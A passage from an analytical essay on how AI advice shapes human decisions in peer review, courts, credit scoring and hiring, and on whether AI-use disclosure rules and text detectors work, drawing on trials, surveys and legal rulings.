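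Reviews under Policy B were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison between papers but not in the one between reviewers, and length seemed to explain about half of that difference.

The result is reassuring about the uses that Policy B permits. It is much weaker evidence about asking a model for a verdict, because the trial compared policies, not uses. A detector classed 48.2% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to Policy A as human-written, against 35.4% under Policy B. If every AI-assisted review scored 0.14 points higher, as in the ICLR 2024 data, that gap of about 13 percentage points would raise the average score by only about 0.02, which the trial could not have detected. This estimate is rough because the two conferences use different scales. Also, if models made some reviewers harsher and others kinder, different papers could be accepted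 without changing the mean score or the acceptance rate.

### A critic that everyone can see

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, who built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), did not let it score papers or recommend decisions. Each AI review cost less than a dollar.

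Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The donation experiment suggests that such answers are unreliable, so the real share could be higher. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and about 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have noticed. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

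This arrangement has an advantage over private use regardless of the AI's quality. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the AI review, and the area chair could read both. If a reviewer privately adopts a model's mistaken objection, the authors can dispute it but cannot point out that it came from a model.

Labelling also helps an area chair count opinions properly. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that scores from AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Three reviewers who each consult a model may therefore appear to agree independently when they have partly repeated one opinion. The same paper found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but this is weaker evidence because human scores help determine acceptance.

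### Authors who ask for criticism

For twelve days in January 2026, ICML let authors use Google's Paper Assistant Tool to get criticism of their papers before submission, a use of AI it would soon forbid to reviewers. The tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports on 869 survey responses. Of the respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. ICLR has since offered the tool to its authors.

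It is reasonable to treat authors and reviewers differently. If a proof has a gap, the author should fix it regardless of who noticed, and readers can check the repaired proof. A reviewer contributes an independent opinion, which loses some of its value if it isn't the reviewer's own. For much the same reason, courts let lawyers get help with their arguments but expect witnesses to give their own testimony.

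The survey figures come from people who chose to use the tool and to answer, and the tool's makers helped write the report. Authors' intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that more than 70% of respondents who tried an AI assistant for checking their submissions at another conference, NeurIPS 2024, found it useful, and a similar share planned to revise. But in Chen's survey of reviewers, 78.4% intended to revise after AI feedback and 56.9% did.

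*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more modest estimate from a randomised trial. The researchers generated AI feedback on preprints in 150 fields. For 15,542 preprints, they emailed the authors a link to the feedback in mid-2024, and for 15,478 others they sent nothing. Over the next month, the first group posted 12.55% more revised versions than the second. Because few authors revise in any given month, this amounted to about one extra revision for every 200 papers.

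Many recipients probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments could be much larger. The effect was clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries and those early in their careers, who may have fewer colleagues to ask. However, the control group received no email, so simply being reminded of the paper may have prompted some of the revisions.

More revisions do not necessarily make a paper better. Wang and colleagues found signs that the extra changes concerned substance more than grammar, but they did not have experts judge whether the papers had improved. In the experiments in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a model rewrote papers using AI reviews of them, with no human involved. The changes were cosmetic, yet they raised the scores from AI reviewers. An author who keeps revising until the AI feedback is favorable may be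 improving the paper or only learning what produces favorable feedback.

When thousands of authors consult one AI tool in the same fortnight, many will probably get the same requests for another comparison or a longer limitations section, which would likely make their papers more alike. That is welcome where the field has been careless, but less so where a paper has good reason to be unusual. The trial by Wang and colleagues did not measure whether papers grew more alike, but it did find a small difference in later AI use. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, the estimated share of AI-written text in abstracts over the following year was 15.0% for those who had received the AI feedback and 14.2% for those who had not.

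### Asking reviewers for their own opinion first

Medical journals put more weight on confidentiality. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy on AI or ask permission before using it. They may be barred from uploading a manuscript because it is the authors' private communication until publication. Those who use AI should tell the journal and make sure the content is valid. ICMJE does not separate polishing a review from forming its verdict, so a reviewer with permission could in principle ask AI to list a manuscript's weaknesses and disclose that use.

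ICLR's 2026 rules were similar but had clearer penalties. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated reviews, ICLR announced that it would use detectors only to select reviews for area chairs to examine. Reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

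Like a lawyer's signature, this does little about an unfair verdict that contains no false statement.

ICLR has gone further in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which now requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and everything they exchanged with the model. Authors do not see the original, but senior organisers may. A substantial mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation, as does using AI to write the original.

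Of these rules, ICLR's policy comes closest to measuring AI's influence, because organisers can compare a reviewer's first assessment with the final review. If the first calls a paper "solid but unexciting" and the second fiercely rejects it, they can ask what changed. The policy also makes AI polishing inconvenient, apparently on purpose, since ICLR suggests that reviewers submit their original text instead.

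The duty to hand over the original has a gap, though, because it applies only if AI generated or edited part of the review. A reviewer who asks a model for weaknesses and types them up himself must still disclose that he used AI, but he could argue that he need not submit an earlier assessment. He may not have one if he consulted the model before forming a view.

A tool that the conference provides could record such exchanges. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 in which volunteer reviewers work without AI on some papers, with an open-ended AI assistant on others, and with a more structured one on the rest. The conference logs every exchange, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had. Such logs would show whether a reviewer asked what a theorem meant or what was wrong with it, the distinction that ICML could not enforce. They would not record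 a reviewer's use of a different chatbot.

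## Recommendations: when advice settles the outcome

A peer reviewer who asks a model for a verdict usually does so in private and often against the rules. Courts, banks and personnel departments openly use software bought for that purpose. A judge may see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss his court date, and a hiring tool ranks applicants before a recruiter has read a CV. The usual rule for such tools is that AI may advise, but a person decides and answers for the decision.

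The rule makes sense if the person really decides, but she may only approve a result that she hasn't examined and might not have reached herself. Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output, could lead her to accept a warning that the papers on her desk contradict. Anchoring, the pull of the first figure a person sees, could draw her towards a number whether it is a program's score or a prosecutor's demand for eight years. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several experiments in which judges and jurors were prone to anchoring.

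### How judges use AI

In October 2026, England's judges committed themselves to the usual rule that AI should "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes their approach as "cautious but positive" and makes adoption subject to strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement is for the senior judges who oversee AI adoption with the court service and the Ministry of Justice. Individual judges have separate advice, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name.

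A program that transcribes a hearing clearly supports the judge, and one that issues the judgment clearly replaces her. The distinction is less clear when a program summarises 400 pages of evidence and proposes a finding, and the judge adopts it after reading only the summary. She has legally made the decision, but the program chose the facts she considered.

American judges seem to use AI mostly for the earlier stages of a case. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). About a fifth formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and roughly a quarter had no official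 policy. Judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply, and use may well have grown in the year since.

Research and document review help determine which precedents and facts a judge weighs, even though they sound like support. Human assistants already have this kind of influence. A judge writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, describes how a clerk preparing a memo frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authorities. The judge admits they cannot pinpoint every small judgement that shaped a ruling. A judge who sincerely says that AI only supported her decision may therefore be wrong.

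### A risk score at sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on such an assurance in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and imposed six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula that the company kept secret.

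The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include a warning about its limitations, for example that it describes how groups of offenders behave and not what a particular offender will do.

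The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he had no way of knowing, because he had already seen the rating. Independent reasons for the sentence don't show that the score made no difference either. A long criminal record could justify four years or six, so a judge could point to the record even if the score had moved him from four to six. A provisional sentence, written down before he opened the report, would have been much better evidence.

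### What happened when judges saw the score

Two randomised American trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. The scores are based on the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as setting cash bail or releasing the defendant without requiring money.

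*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers calculated a program's recommendation in every case but gave it to the judge in a randomly chosen half. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of those where the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and seeing the recommendation added only about 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5% figure alone is not evidence of rubber-stamping. The share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

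To tell whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to solve the problem of selective labels. If a judge releases a man and he commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but if the judge sets bail for a man who would have behaved without it, nobody finds out. Because of the random assignment, both halves of the trial should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one half, the judge must be setting unnecessary bail for fewer of them there. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the error rates of the two halves without knowing the total number of errors in either.

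The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They were harsher than the judge's own decisions, and always following them would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the judge had good reason not to follow them blindly. But the judge was not especially good at identifying the wrong ones.

The score had a larger effect in Utah, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from four counties. Judges set cash bail when the program recommended release in 52.7% of the cases where they did not see the score and 46.1% of those where they did. Among only the cases where the program recommended release, judges agreed about 20% of the time without seeing the recommendation and about 28% of the time after seeing it, so they still rejected most recommendations for release.

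Whether the Utah decisions were better depends on what one wants from bail. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, not whether bail would prevent it. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of missing court. One would turn up if he stood to lose money, and the other is too disorganised for bail to make any difference. They have the same score, but bail is useful only for the first man. Imai and colleagues therefore tried different weights for three harms: bail itself, crimes that happen despite bail, and bail imposed on people who would have caused no trouble. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail itself, the more often decisions made with the score rated better. Under other weights, the results were inconclusive, or the decisions of judges who never saw the score rated better.

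### Ignoring good advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find no evidence that judges rely on it too much, and judges seem more inclined to disregard it. Virginia gives judges a risk assessment at sentencing, and the influence of those assessments declined over time.

This may lead judges to make worse decisions. The review describes a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm made the release decisions for real bail cases. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges had given too much weight to the current charge, releasing risky defendants accused of minor offences and detaining safer ones accused of serious offences.

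Some judges override the algorithm for reasons it cannot take into account. Angelova and colleagues, also discussed in the review, found that a subset of the 62 judges they studied beat the algorithm when they overrode it. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. So a court cannot tell from the override rate alone whether its judges are exercising judgement or being stubborn.

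These studies may also understate how much judges would follow a tool in everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of a trial can change how readily a judge responds to advice. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases still has to decide the rest without one, a habit she might lose if every file came with a score. The scores were also bare numbers from a simple formula, whereas a language model can give fluent reasons for its recommendation.

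### Recommendations with reasons attached

More recent experiments have tested language models on legal work. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The court can rule for the creditor by default in these cases, but only if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the California court they studied, staff have a few minutes to check each file, which averages about 55 pages, against about a dozen requirements.

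Even without AI, staff at this court had trouble doing more than ratify requests. In a sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with major defects, such as a claim filed too late. The court had not rejected any of the 100 on the grounds the researchers checked.

The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and linked its reasons to quotations in the case file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster, and both differences were statistically significant. On whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, students alone were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 86%, and students using the assistant 88%. Advice should work this way, with the person and the assistant each catching some of the other's mistakes.

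The assistant did not always improve students' results. When checking whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time, but students scored 90% with or without its help, so they must have rejected some good advice. On the debtor's address, assisted students caught 16 of 24 defects and unassisted students caught 18. Some may have trusted the assistant too much, but two cases are too few to be sure.

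The students had ten minutes per case, but court staff may have as little as four. The assistant might be more useful to people with less time, but they would also have less chance to follow its links and check. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before deploying the tool permanently.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a far larger trial in Pakistan, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant grounded in Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course. Judges trained on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those given the tool without that training.

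Districts with more of the trained judges closed more cases. In a district with the median share, the increase was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals did not rise, and the judges' written opinions seemed no worse. When another model compared opinions from before and after the trial, it rated the later one better in 59% of pairs for judges with the tool and training, compared with 42% for the control group. These are indirect measures of quality. Many losing parties never appeal, and higher courts can take years to correct a bad decision. The researchers did not measure how often the tool changed who won.

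Their chat logs are better evidence of who was deciding. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently fixed the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion with little input from them. A judge might still reject the answer, so we cannot count each of these prompts as a decision made by AI. But the English judges' commitment is meant to exclude this sort of delegation, and an ordinary judgment would not reveal it.

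### How a credit score became a decision

Many people never learn how much weight an official gave to a score, a problem that data protection law partly addresses. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An obvious way around this rule is to have a person sign the decision. According to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, the word "solely" had long worried lawyers.

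The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, calling that a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, OQ went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

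In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges reasoned as follows:

1. A score can be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble refers to "a measure" that significantly affects a person, which is broad enough to cover a calculation of somebody's creditworthiness.
2. The calculation was wholly automated. SCHUFA's software evaluated personal data to predict whether someone would repay a loan, which the GDPR calls profiling.
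3. The score significantly affected OQ. The German court had found that lenders draw "strongly" on it, and that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.
4. A narrower reading would leave people unprotected. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

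The judges concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit. Such decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The judges left it to the German court to examine whether German law met those conditions.

The second step mattered most. The judges applied "solely" to the calculation of the score and not to the refusal of the loan, so a bank employee's signature could not take SCHUFA outside the rule. The fourth step is a good practical argument for this reading, since it gives the duty to explain to the only company that can. The first step is more debatable. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that a score is less clearly a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's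 description of how lenders behave.

A future claimant would therefore have to prove that description. One refusal letter would not be enough, because she would need evidence of what lenders do with many low-scoring applicants, and lenders hold those records. The CJEU also did not say how often a recipient must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and Wisconsin's rate of three times out of four is well below "almost all".

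Even when a bank's staff agree with almost all of a score's recommendations, that doesn't show that the score influenced them. Staff who never saw the score might still refuse most of the same people because of low incomes or existing debts, just as the Wisconsin judge agreed with most recommendations without seeing them. A bank could measure the score's influence by withholding it from staff in a random sample of applications and comparing the results. Few banks would volunteer for this, but a regulator could reasonably ask for it when a company insists that its staff make up their own minds.

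### Tests based on purpose and weight

The EU's AI Act is meant to settle the question before anyone uses the system. It classes AI as high-risk when used for certain purposes, including assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and helping judges to interpret facts and law. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must be intended for one of four limited roles, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a person has already completed, or preparing for an assessment. The preamble's examples of preparation include indexing and searching files or translating documents. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a credit score like SCHUFA's could not qualify.

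The system's supplier makes this assessment and must document it before putting the system on the market. The main evidence is therefore what the supplier intends the system to do. Suppliers can then know their duties in advance, but their intentions are a weak guide to how much the system influences decisions. A tool that summarises job applications might look preparatory, yet a recruiter who reads only the summaries will never see what the tool left out. For much the same reason, ICML did not let its reviewers ask a model for a summary.

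New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers who use one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates beforehand. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

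An employer can easily avoid the weighting test. Suppose a company gives an AI score a weight of 30% and the interview and CV 35% each. The score does not outweigh either, so the company passes. But if interviewers give nearly everyone 7 out of 10 and most shortlisted CVs earn the same mark, the AI score will determine who ranks first. The score's influence depends on its official weight and on how much each criterion varies between candidates.

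Outsiders also struggle to tell whether an employer is complying. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The others may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs did not substantially assist anyone, a judgement employers make themselves.

| Rule | What matters | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
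| *State v. Loomis* | Whether other reasons independently support the sentence | The judge's stated reasons |
| SCHUFA | Whether recipients draw strongly on the score | What recipients did with many low-scoring people |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system has a limited purpose and does not materially influence the outcome | The supplier's documented assessment |
| Local Law 144 | Whether the output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules another conclusion | The employer's weights and hiring records |

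SCHUFA comes closest to testing influence, because it depends on how people treat a score in practice. The experiments on advice show that the most useful evidence is a record of a person's view before the advice arrived, but none of these rules requires one.

### Who takes the blame?

If advice settles the outcome and the person who signed the decision must answer for it, she may take the blame for a system she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

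One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. But a light on their control panel had misled them, because it showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

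A clerk who reviews default judgments could end up in the same position. Suppose the assistant wrongly reports that a creditor sued in time, and the clerk, who has four minutes for the file, approves the judgment. A woman then loses part of her wages to a debt the creditor could no longer enforce. Investigators will find the clerk's name on the approval and a link beside the recommendation that would have revealed the mistake, but they may not ask who decided that four minutes was enough.

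One reply is that a person who can refuse a recommendation should answer for accepting it. The clerk was free to reject it, and the court employed her for that purpose. Excusing her because the software was wrong would give reviewers less reason to check and leave the woman who lost her wages with nobody to complain to. This reply is persuasive for judges, who can take more time over a case and must give reasons, and the Utah judges rejected most of the program's recommendations to release. For the same reason, lawyers have to answer for fictitious cases that a chatbot supplied, since they could have looked them up.

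But the freedom to refuse is much less useful without the time and information to exercise it. The clerk can reject any recommendation, but she cannot read 55 pages in four minutes, so she has to guess which ones to doubt. A bank employee can approve a loan despite a low SCHUFA score, but cannot examine the calculation behind it. Both may also expect more trouble for overriding the software than for following it. If a borrower defaults after the employee ignored a low score, the file will show that she ignored it, but nobody will find out if she refuses a borrower who would have repaid.

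It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could reasonably have checked and to make someone else answer for the rest. The CJEU did this in part by making SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, justify it, rather than leaving the bank to defend a number it could not explain. A similar rule for the California court would hold the clerk responsible if she ignored a highlighted date that was plainly too old, and the supplier responsible if the assistant misread the document. The managers who set the workload would answer for giving her four minutes.

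## Whether disclosure informs or protects anyone

Readers of an article, essay or brief usually learn about AI's part in it only if the writer discloses it, whereas a clerk who approves a default judgment knows that software recommended it. Many rules for courts, journals and schools depend on writers' disclosure. These rules do some good if writers comply, if somebody can identify those who don't, and if the disclosure helps readers.

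### How many writers say so

The JAMA Network, a US group of medical journals, has required authors to disclose AI use since August 2023. By the end of October 2025, authors had disclosed it in only 3.3% of more than 105,000 submissions, though the rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97% over the period, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 British-based journals in 2024. It contrasts this with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI.

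Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported" and that journals have to trust authors to be honest.

He is probably right about the underreporting, but the gap between 5.7% and 76% exaggerates it because the surveys asked researchers about their work in general, while the journals asked about one manuscript. A researcher who uses a chatbot only to plan lectures would count as an AI user in the survey but have nothing to declare about her paper.

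*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from JAMA Network Open, one of the journals with a disclosure rule. The detector flagged 195 of the articles, including 11.3% of those published in March 2025. Only six of the 195 included a disclosure that a language model had helped with the writing.

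Some of the 195 were surely flagged by mistake, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles even before chatbots were popular. Others date from before the journal required disclosure. The researchers searched the acknowledgments for names such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they would have missed a disclosure that didn't name the tool. In the BMJ study, 31.4% of the authors who disclosed AI use did not name the tool. These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but they are too small to explain why 189 of the 195 had no statement.

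He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, report an even lower rate. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. By early 2025 the rate had reached 0.43%, and He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. They looked only in the methods and acknowledgments, so they missed disclosures made to the editor in a cover letter or on a form. Their method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and many journals exempt some polishing from disclosure.

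One study found that AI text increased just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Most of these policies only ask authors to declare AI use, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they failed.

Mathematicians have quickly become much more open about using AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In the two fields that De Bie checked in September, 34.9% of 152 preprints disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself and another 5.3% for language, typesetting or figures. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine.

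A higher disclosure rate can mean that more people use AI or that more of those who use it say so, so neither the rise in mathematics nor the difference between mathematics and medicine measures honesty. The medical figures are also from 2025 or earlier, when models could do much less.

In De Bie's count, 55.9% of preprints had no statement about AI use, and only 3.9% stated that the authors had not used AI. A reader who finds no statement can't tell whether the authors didn't use AI or used it without disclosing it, so De Bie wants authors who used none to say so. Some medical journals have adopted a similar approach. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that the Journal of Clinical Investigation and its sister journal now require an explicit statement in every paper they publish.

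A mandatory question forces authors to answer, but they can still answer falsely. The BMJ journals already asked every author such a question in 2024, and 94.3% of manuscripts came in without a disclosure.

### What a flag is worth

If writers don't disclose their AI use, an institution may turn to a detector. Detectors can flag human text as AI (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative).

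Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. Its detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 90 AI essays and 18 of the 900 written by students, so 18 of the 108 accused students, or one in six, are innocent.

The proportion of accusations that are wrong depends heavily on how common AI essays are. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000, the same detector would catch 18 of them and flag about 20 essays that students wrote themselves. Just over half of the accused students would be innocent, because there would be fewer AI essays to catch.

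The research group Epoch AI measured the error rates of three commercial AI-text detectors, in the versions available in June 2026. It tested them on 495 passages that 99 established writers had published before ChatGPT existed, and on passages by three leading models. Each detector caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from a short prompt. When a model imitated an author's style from five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. In scientific writing, the three missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations.

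Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%. The true error rates of Pangram and GPTZero could still be above zero, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would make no mistakes on 495 of them about one time in 20. The table applies these rates to the university's 1,000 essays, assuming that every AI essay imitates the student's style.

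| Case | AI essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 AI essays, the detector in the example | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 20 AI essays, the same detector | 18 | 20 | 52% |
| 100 AI essays, Originality.ai's measured rates | 82 | 35 | 30% |
| 100 AI essays, Pangram's miss rate and a 0.6% false-positive rate | 90 | 5 | 6% |

The best detectors are therefore much better than their reputation suggests, at least on this kind of text. But Epoch AI's human writers were well-known bloggers, published short-story writers and scientists, while a university also has to judge work by first-year students and people writing in a second language. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that writing in a second language may affect how detectors perform.

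An institution can also choose how high a detector must score a text before flagging it. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what share of honest texts it is willing to flag, then set the threshold to match. They tested the same three detectors and an open-source one, and only Pangram could keep false flags to 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. They recommend a strict cap on false flags for schools, partly because it makes students less likely to be flagged for correcting their grammar.

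Even with false positives capped at 0.5%, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays a year could make 100 false accusations. A flag by itself is a poor basis for punishment, but it is a reasonable one for asking a student about her essay or comparing it with something she wrote under supervision, as the Hamburg teacher did.

Even a perfect detector would identify only who or what produced the wording. It would not detect the model's influence if an official let a model raise the score she gave from 4 to 7 and then wrote the reasons herself.

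### What readers do with a disclosure

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had 407 people write a short essay or story. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT edit their text, and some had it write the first draft. Another 786 people then each rated six of these pieces on a scale of up to five stars. The researchers told about half of the raters how the writer had used AI and told the rest nothing.

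Disclosing AI help lowered ratings, most clearly when ChatGPT had written the draft. Telling raters that a writer had worked alone made no noticeable difference. Raters who were told about AI help and raters who weren't scored the same pool of texts, so the drop came from the disclosure, not the quality of the writing. Disclosure also often made raters disagree more about the same piece, and raters who were confident in their own writing marked AI-assisted work down more. With disclosure, AI-drafted essays became less common among the top-ranked essays, but AI-drafted stories did not become less common among the top-ranked stories.

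Guanlin Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence about manuscripts in peer review. That goes too far, because the raters were online workers judging pieces of 200 to 250 words. A reviewer of a drug trial has data to examine and may care much less about who drafted the discussion section, or she may care more because her own standing rests on writing such papers.

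If disclosure makes readers more critical, it might also protect them from being persuaded. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw one saying a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading the message.

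The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.11 points. The margin of error makes it unlikely that the label reduced persuasion by even two points. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

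The label informed people that a model wrote the argument, but this did not help them resist it, because they still did not know what was wrong with it. Similarly, writers who were warned about a biased autocomplete tool did not know which suggestions to discount.

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is limited because it used policies on which people had weak opinions, and its "expert AI model" label is more flattering than the plain "AI + GENERATED" icon that the European code offers. Labels might have more effect on readers who hold firm views or distrust the source. Older participants did seem to react more negatively to an AI label than to a human one, but the other subgroups did not.

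Together, the two experiments found that readers thought less of a writer who had used AI but found the AI's arguments no less convincing. Disclosure rules can therefore harm the writer's reputation without protecting the reader.

Whether that penalty is fair depends on what the work is for. A teacher should give an essay less credit after learning that a model drafted it, but a reviewer learns very little about whether daily walks prevent falls from the fact that a model drafted the physiotherapist's discussion section.

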